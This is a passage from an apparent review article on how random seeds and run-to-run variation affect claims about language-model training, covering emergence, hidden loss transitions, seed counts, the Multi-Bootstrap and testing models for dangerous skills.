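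A researcher could therefore use the same training run to claim gradual improvement, based on the average, or emergence, based on one subtask. For tests that require several skills, the theory predicts a jump when a model learns those skills at about the same scale, and steady progress when it learns them at widely separated scales. Whether a benchmark shows emergence then depends partly on which skills its designers combined.

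Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most fell over several sizes. They suggest that this is because most tokens depend on many skills, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They also warn that the sharp drops could be noise, and that checking this would require several seeds per size. With 10 million tokens and only one model per size, some curves will look abrupt by chance.

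Even in the artificial task, results varied less smoothly with network size than with the amount of data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the initialisation may influence which subtasks a network learns, and they had used the same seed for all the data experiments. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. Researchers still build on the theory, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit performance.

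### Transitions that the average loss conceals

In the artificial task, the researchers knew the subtasks in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) searched for sudden transitions without specifying subtasks first. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000, which would suggest that the model learned little afterwards.

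They first grouped digits whose losses followed similar curves. These groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but they did not separate out the digits that involved a carry. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

The researchers then divided each change in loss among different directions of movement in the space of the model's weights. For one digit, the part of the change due to one direction is approximately

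change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. They chose directions along which the loss curved most sharply. When they grouped digits by these partial changes, one group consisted of 97% carries. About 36% of the groups had a sudden change after step 1,000, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss.

Chance is unlikely to explain a group with a high share of carries. The method forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one, but a group along one of the top two directions already contained 90% carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 usable directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. One of these groups involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

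A model can change suddenly along one direction without a sudden change in its answers, because movement along other directions can offset it. The total loss on the same digits often fell smoothly. These results are therefore better evidence about how models learn than about when a user would notice a new skill. The method also needs frequent checkpoints. The transitions in the addition task took place within about 4,000 steps, and Pythia's usual spacing would provide only four checkpoints in that period.

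A task score can also hide gradual progress. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly developed useful internal features while they still performed poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Measuring those features would have revealed steady learning before the score jumped.

### Tasks as a sample

Psychologists have long argued about how far a result applies beyond the materials used to obtain it. Suppose 100 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and read the nouns faster. Testing another thousand people on the same words would make the result more certain for those 20 words but provide no new evidence about other nouns and verbs. Herbert Clark made the problem widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Coleman had raised it in 1964, as the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out.

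Tal Yarkoni extended the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2022). Psychologists routinely treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a population, but few do the same for test items, tasks or research sites, even when they intend their conclusions to apply beyond the ones they studied. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives and lead to sweeping claims with little connection to the statistics behind them. Testing a hundred seeds of a language model on one task still samples only one task, so extra seeds don't show whether a result holds for other tasks, just as they don't show whether it holds for other corpora.

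Data from Elhelo and colleagues show roughly how much the choice of format matters. They divided the variation in their model's log-probabilities for correct answers into four parts. Differences between formats accounted for 84% of the variation early in training, at about step 14,000, and still accounted for 60% at the end of the main phase. A researcher looking for when knowledge emerges would therefore be studying the period when the choice of format matters most.

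In the finished model, format alone accounted for only 3%, differences between facts for 35%, and different wordings for 39%. The other 23% came from combinations of fact and format, meaning facts that the model handles unusually well or badly in one format. After an approximate correction for the limited number of formats and wordings, the shares are 29% for facts, 43% for wordings and 24% for combinations.

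Suppose researchers want to rank facts by how well the model knows them. If they use F formats with W wordings in each, the share of the differences in score that reflects the facts themselves is about

0.29 / (0.29 + 0.24/F + 0.43/(F × W))

Ten wordings in one format give 0.51, while the same number of questions split into two wordings in each of five formats gives 0.76. Adding more wordings in a single format cannot raise the result above 0.55.

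Even six formats are a small sample for estimating when a skill appears. If a seventh were drawn at random from the same pool, there would be a 2 in 7 chance (29%) that the skill would appear in it earlier than in any of the first six or later than in all of them. For m formats the chance is 2/(m + 1), so reducing it to 5% takes 39 formats.

These calculations treat the formats as a random sample, but researchers chose them by hand. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) argues against Yarkoni that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, and that the concept is more than the set of its measurements. There is likewise no complete list of the tasks that count as arithmetic or knowledge. This is a good reason not to present an average over a few tasks as a precise estimate of a capability, but it does less to justify relying on one task, because tasks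 chosen by hand can still show that a claim is too broad. Two formats were enough to show that the jump at 800 billion tokens was not the point at which the model acquired the knowledge that MMLU tests.

Another commentary on Yarkoni, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, rather than from repeated observation. Understanding induction heads, for example, gives us reason to expect progress on any task that requires copying from earlier text. But researchers also need to test a theory on more than one task. The idea that a model stores each fact once is simple and plausible, and researchers discovered its failure only when they tested the same facts in several formats.

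### Claims about a single task

None of this applies to a claim about only one well-defined task. The blog post on the stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy notes that leaving out the variation between items is not always a mistake. For example, the claim "This model scores 78.7% on MMLU with lettered options" can be tested without sampling other tasks. If the claim covers only the 14,042 questions in the test, it also needs no margin of error for the choice of questions.

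Sometimes the narrow claim is the useful one. A developer whose software accepts only a letter from A to D needs to know when a model can answer in that format, and a better score in the cloze format would not help. Similarly, a company may want a model to fill in one particular form. In such cases, the format is part of the skill, so a jump in the score reflects a real change in what the model can do for its users.

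But the claim has to stay narrow. Madaan and colleagues observed that the model began to answer lettered MMLU questions at about 800 billion tokens. Saying that it began to "show academic knowledge" would extend the claim to other tasks, and saying "models trained with this recipe" instead of "the model" would extend it to other seeds.

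## What researchers do when they can afford only a few runs

Claims about a training recipe need more than one run, but few laboratories can pay for many. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined how researchers handle this in 85 papers on language processing published between 2015 and 2021. Bethard found them by searching the ACL Anthology, a large archive for the field, for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network".

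| What the papers did with seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with several seeds and kept the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Combined models from several seeds into one system | Safe | 13 |
| Measured how much results vary with the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Used one fixed seed throughout | Risky | 24 |
| Compared methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

The two risky uses account for 48 papers, or 56%. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that never mention a seed, and many of those probably used just one. Bethard found no sign that practice had improved over the years.

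According to Bethard, the same software can give different results with the same seed, especially on GPUs, so fixing the seed does not guarantee the reproducibility that researchers often give as their reason for doing it. A fixed seed is also untuned, so the result may understate what the architecture can do. A fair comparison of two architectures has to vary the learning rate and other settings as well as the seed, because architectures differ in how they respond to those settings.

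Varying only the seed is the right way to test how reliably a training recipe works, because the learning rate is part of the recipe. It is too narrow a test for a claim about an architecture in general. Keeping the best of several runs with different seeds is fine for someone who needs one good model, but it is misleading as evidence about a recipe, since even an unreliable recipe may succeed once in several tries.

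### Comparisons at billions of parameters

In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that repeated runs are uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods at larger model sizes. They cite two recent comparisons, covering models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that used one run per method. They give only these two examples, not a survey like Bethard's. Exceptions include Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models and the eight seeds in *Physics of Language Models*, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

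Hu and colleagues tested whether training improves if the rows of a model's weight matrices stay at right angles to each other. They used three seeds for nearly every main setting, at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. In one test, they applied this constraint to blocks of eight rows and compared each model with a control that had the same seed. The constraint changed the loss by +0.0021, −0.0018 and +0.0022. With only the second seed, they would have seen a small improvement. The average change was +0.0008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0049 to +0.0065, so they could not tell from three seeds whether the constraint helps or hurts. With blocks of 32 rows, the loss increased for all three seeds, by 0.0052 on average, and the interval excluded zero.

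In another setting, training broke down with seed 42 but worked with the other two seeds. Hu and colleagues used seed 42 for most of their preliminary tests. If they had used only that seed, they might have concluded that the method cannot train a model of that size.

The number of runs needed also depends on the test. The losses of three control models were within 0.0015 of each other on held-out web text similar to the training data, but 0.06 to 0.11 apart on code, mathematical proofs and scientific papers. So three seeds were enough to rank several methods on web text, but not on the other material.

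Researchers often need only a few runs to compare loss on familiar text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) repeated a batch-size experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using three separately drawn samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation in loss between samples was at most 0.0032, much less than the differences between batch sizes, and a batch size of 64 gave the lowest loss every time. But samples drawn in the same way resemble each other, so this does not show that 64 would be best for a different kind of text.

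### How many seeds a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate the necessary number of seeds before they start. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference they hope to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs at least

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

seeds. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. Because Δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds.

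*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied this formula to its fine-tuning experiments, where three seeds had given a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The largest effect of any change to data or recipe was 6.3 points. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take 40. The researchers could afford neither. With three seeds per recipe, they could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

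The figure of 11 is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. The confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the formula gives 3 seeds at the low end and about 400 at the high end. A small pilot experiment can therefore show that seeds matter, but not how many the main experiment needs.

The formula also assumes that results vary around a single average. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like two normal runs and a failure. When a recipe sometimes fails, researchers may want to compare failure rates instead, which takes many more runs. With the same error rates as before, a laboratory would need about 80 runs of each recipe to distinguish a 30% failure rate from a 10% one.

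Even so, the extra seeds were worth running, because they led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They also showed that some results did not need more seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek when asked a question in Greek, which the original model never did, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

One accuracy result held up because the researchers had tested it across many recipes. They compared 15 separately trained models and linked a 6.9-point difference to a second phase of training (p = 0.0008). Laboratories can deliberately vary several factors at once across a set of runs, so that each run provides evidence about all of them, even though no recipe is repeated exactly.

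### The Multi-Bootstrap

An experiment with several seeds has at least two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of runs and the limited number of test questions. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. They introduced it with MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models that differ only in their starting weights and data order. Suppose researchers want to know whether a change improves the average score over all possible seeds. They have a score for every model on every question, both with and without the change, and proceed as follows:

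1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25 available, returning each one before drawing the next. Some models will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw test questions in the same way, until there are as many as in the original test.
3. Calculate the average score with and without the change, using only the models and questions drawn, and record the difference.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.
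5. Use the spread of the recorded differences as the uncertainty of the result. The share of differences below zero is the p-value for the claim that the change improves the score.

If researchers apply the change to existing models, they use the same draw of models to compute the averages with and without the change. This pairing removes much of the variation between seeds from the comparison. If they trained the two groups separately, they draw models separately for each group but use the same questions for both.

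Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score measured how closely the system's treatment of 60 occupations followed the actual proportions of men and women in them. Accuracy hardly differed between the 25 models, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each model further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

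Next, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. These models had an average bias score of 0.19, which was not significantly different from 0.26 (p = 0.13). If the researchers had ignored the uncertainty from using only 60 occupations, they would have got p = 0.005 and concluded that the extra training helped. Most of the uncertainty came from the small number of occupations, so adding more seeds would have done little to resolve the question.

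The Multi-Bootstrap is less reliable with very few runs. With three models, its first step has 27 equally likely outcomes, including one that draws the highest-scoring model three times and one that draws the lowest-scoring model three times. Each of these has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, ignoring variation from the test questions. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three will fall on the same side 25% of the time, and the interval will contain the true average only 75% of the time. Hu and colleagues used Student's t-distribution instead, which gives wider intervals when there are few runs.

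### Repeating only some of the experiment

A laboratory that cannot repeat every run can repeat the comparison that matters most, as *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* did at 3 billion parameters. For its single runs, including those of its largest models (7 billion parameters), the paper relied on variation between checkpoints from the second half of training. This variation can show that a score fluctuates, but not that one model has had an advantage since the start.

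Choosing which results to repeat can introduce bias. Researchers who repeat a result because it looked impressive should leave the first run out of the new average, since luck probably contributed to it. They can also repeat the closest comparisons, where noise is most likely to change the conclusion. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), which proposes changes to a training algorithm, repeated two methods in four settings with small margins. It reused the original seed because running new seeds for every setting would have taken too much compute. The loss changed by at most 0.0029.

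The paper acknowledges that a rerun with the same seed checks whether a result can be repeated, not whether it holds for other seeds. Such a rerun may still show some of the same variation, since even a tiny disturbance made Jordan's image classifiers differ almost as much as a new seed did. But how much the two runs differ depends partly on the hardware and software. On a fully deterministic system they would be identical, even if the training recipe were very sensitive to the seed.

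Laboratories also train small models several times and large ones only once, because large runs take far more computing time. *ReScraper* describes this as common practice. In that project, one pretraining run took 26 GPU hours at 400 million parameters, 240 at 1.4 billion and 740 at 2.8 billion. Training with five seeds on each of two corpora took about 260 GPU hours at the smallest size. At the largest size, it would have taken 7,400, half the GPU time used by the entire project.

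ReScraper's corpus beat the best competing corpus by 0.012 at 2.8 billion parameters, with one run each. If the noise was the same as at 400 million parameters, that lead is a little over two standard deviations. The similar lead at 1.4 billion parameters needs more caution, because the researchers chose the final version of ReScraper by its score at that size.

Evidence is mixed on whether noise stays the same as models grow. On one data mixture, Hu and colleagues found that the standard deviation in loss fell from between 0.0011 and 0.0014 at 360 million parameters to between 0.0001 and 0.0005 at 1.3 billion. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. But when Riazhskykh and colleagues trained models first on bracket languages, identical setups gave inconsistent results at larger sizes too. In Pythia, the only two outlier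 runs were at the largest of the five sizes.

The effect under study can also change with model size. Hu and colleagues found that a more flexible version of their constraint, applied only to matrices that control attention, lowered the loss by 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, 0.0011 at 1.3 billion and 0.0007 at 3.1 billion. Running more seeds at the smallest size would have made the first number more precise, but it would not have shown that the benefit nearly disappears in larger models.

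### Shared checkpoints and public models

Researchers can also save money by branching, which means training one model part of the way and then continuing from that checkpoint several times with different data orders. Ten branches from the halfway point cost as much as five and a half full runs. Shorter branches save more. In the gender-bias experiment, the additional training took 50,000 steps, compared with two million for a new model.

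Sellam and colleagues branched from 25 different models, so their result covers different starting weights. Branching 25 times from one model would have been a much weaker test, because every branch would have started with the same bias, which could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Any skill that emerges before the branching point will appear in every branch, even if the training recipe rarely produces it. The experiments that reset one layer of a pretrained Qwen model have a similar limitation.

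Using public models costs even less, because researchers can test an idea on the 25 MultiBERTs or the 50 Pythia runs without pretraining anything. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the Pythia runs as broadly stable with some identifiable outliers. Other developers can learn from these runs that failures occur, but not how often their own recipes will fail.

Even a close copy of a recipe may give different results. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 MultiBERTs, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading test. Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs on a newer copy of Wikipedia with slightly different settings, and they suggest that both chance and these differences may have contributed to the gaps in scores.

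### Studying one run closely

In research on how models work, analysing one run may take so much effort that repeating the analysis is impractical. Researchers can instead study one model in detail and check the main findings in a few others. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model*, using a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, and three more models trained with different starting weights and data orders.

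They made small changes to each head and measured, for each of many tokens, whether the changes that made the model worse overall also made that token harder to predict. This gave 16 numbers per token, one for each head. They then used UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar numbers close together. Maps from successive checkpoints showed how the model's internal organisation developed.

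Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the model's induction heads formed, tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved away from the other tokens on the map. Spaces that follow many other spaces also formed their own group, which suggests that the model had learned to count them. The other three models produced similar maps, but different heads performed tasks such as induction. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support a general claim about how models trained this way are organised, but not a claim that a particular head always has the same role.

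The researchers used the first model to decide what to look for, so only the other three test the pattern independently. With three successes in three runs, the 95% lower bound on the share of seeds that show the pattern is 37%. If one seed in five produced a different organisation, it would be absent from all three runs about half the time. The four models also share a tokenizer that often treats spaces as separate tokens, and Wang and colleagues warn that the group of spaces may depend on this tokenizer.

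### Testing a model and forecasting the next one

Developers test models for dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between a trained model and the procedure that produced it, and whether such a test needs more than one training run depends on which of the two it is meant to assess. If a developer tests the weights it plans to release, the result does not depend on what another seed would have produced. The developer will learn more from asking additional questions, trying other question formats and training the model a little further than from repeating the training run, since a model can score low on a skill that a little fine-tuning would bring out.

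The test result applies only to the weights tested. If the developer retrains the same recipe with a new seed, the result is a different model that needs its own test. In the gender-bias experiments, a developer whose only model had a bias score of 0.1 could easily have concluded that the recipe was fairly safe in this respect, but the next run might have scored 0.7. Checking accuracy would have done little to reveal this risk, because accuracy was similar across seeds.

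A forecast about the next model is a claim about a recipe that nobody has run yet. Suppose the made-up recipe from earlier, which produces a skill with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at four increasing sizes, produces a dangerous skill. A developer that trains one model at each of the first two sizes has a 63% chance of seeing neither model acquire the skill. It might then expect the third model to lack the skill too, although that model has a 60% chance of acquiring it. With ten models at each of the two smaller sizes, the chance of seeing no successes would be only 1%.

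A single success at a small size is a serious warning, because it proves that the training recipe can produce the skill. Repeated runs can also show that success becomes more likely as models grow. But even many failures cannot rule out that the next, larger model will learn the skill, because the skill may require a larger model than any tested so far.

### The case against repeating everything

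Cost is the main argument against requiring several seeds for every result. Each MultiBERTs model took about 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is very small by current standards. Requiring ten seeds for every experiment would limit many laboratories to models too small for the questions they study.

Extra seeds also use up budget that could go to larger models. With the budget for one 2.8-billion-parameter run, the ReScraper team could have trained 28 models with 400 million parameters. If all 28 lacked a skill, the chance of a model that size learning it would probably be below about 10%, but this would reveal little about the larger size. One larger model with the skill would show that a model of that size can learn it. A single large run can also show whether an improvement found in small models is still present, if the improvement is large compared with the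 noise.

One run per method is often enough to compare methods by loss. At 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters, the best simple method Hu and colleagues tested had a loss 0.012 to 0.013 lower than a standard one, with 95% margins of error between 0.0013 and 0.0025. Almost any pair of single runs would have ranked the two methods correctly. The single-run comparisons they cite may therefore be sound if the differences are this large and the noise is similar.

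The argument for a single large run is much weaker when that run fails to produce a skill. The laboratory cannot tell whether the recipe rarely works or the seed was unlucky, and a hundred successful runs of a smaller model would not resolve this. If the laboratory would use the answer to decide whether to abandon a method or treat the next model as safe, a second run at the same size may be more useful than a first run at a larger one.
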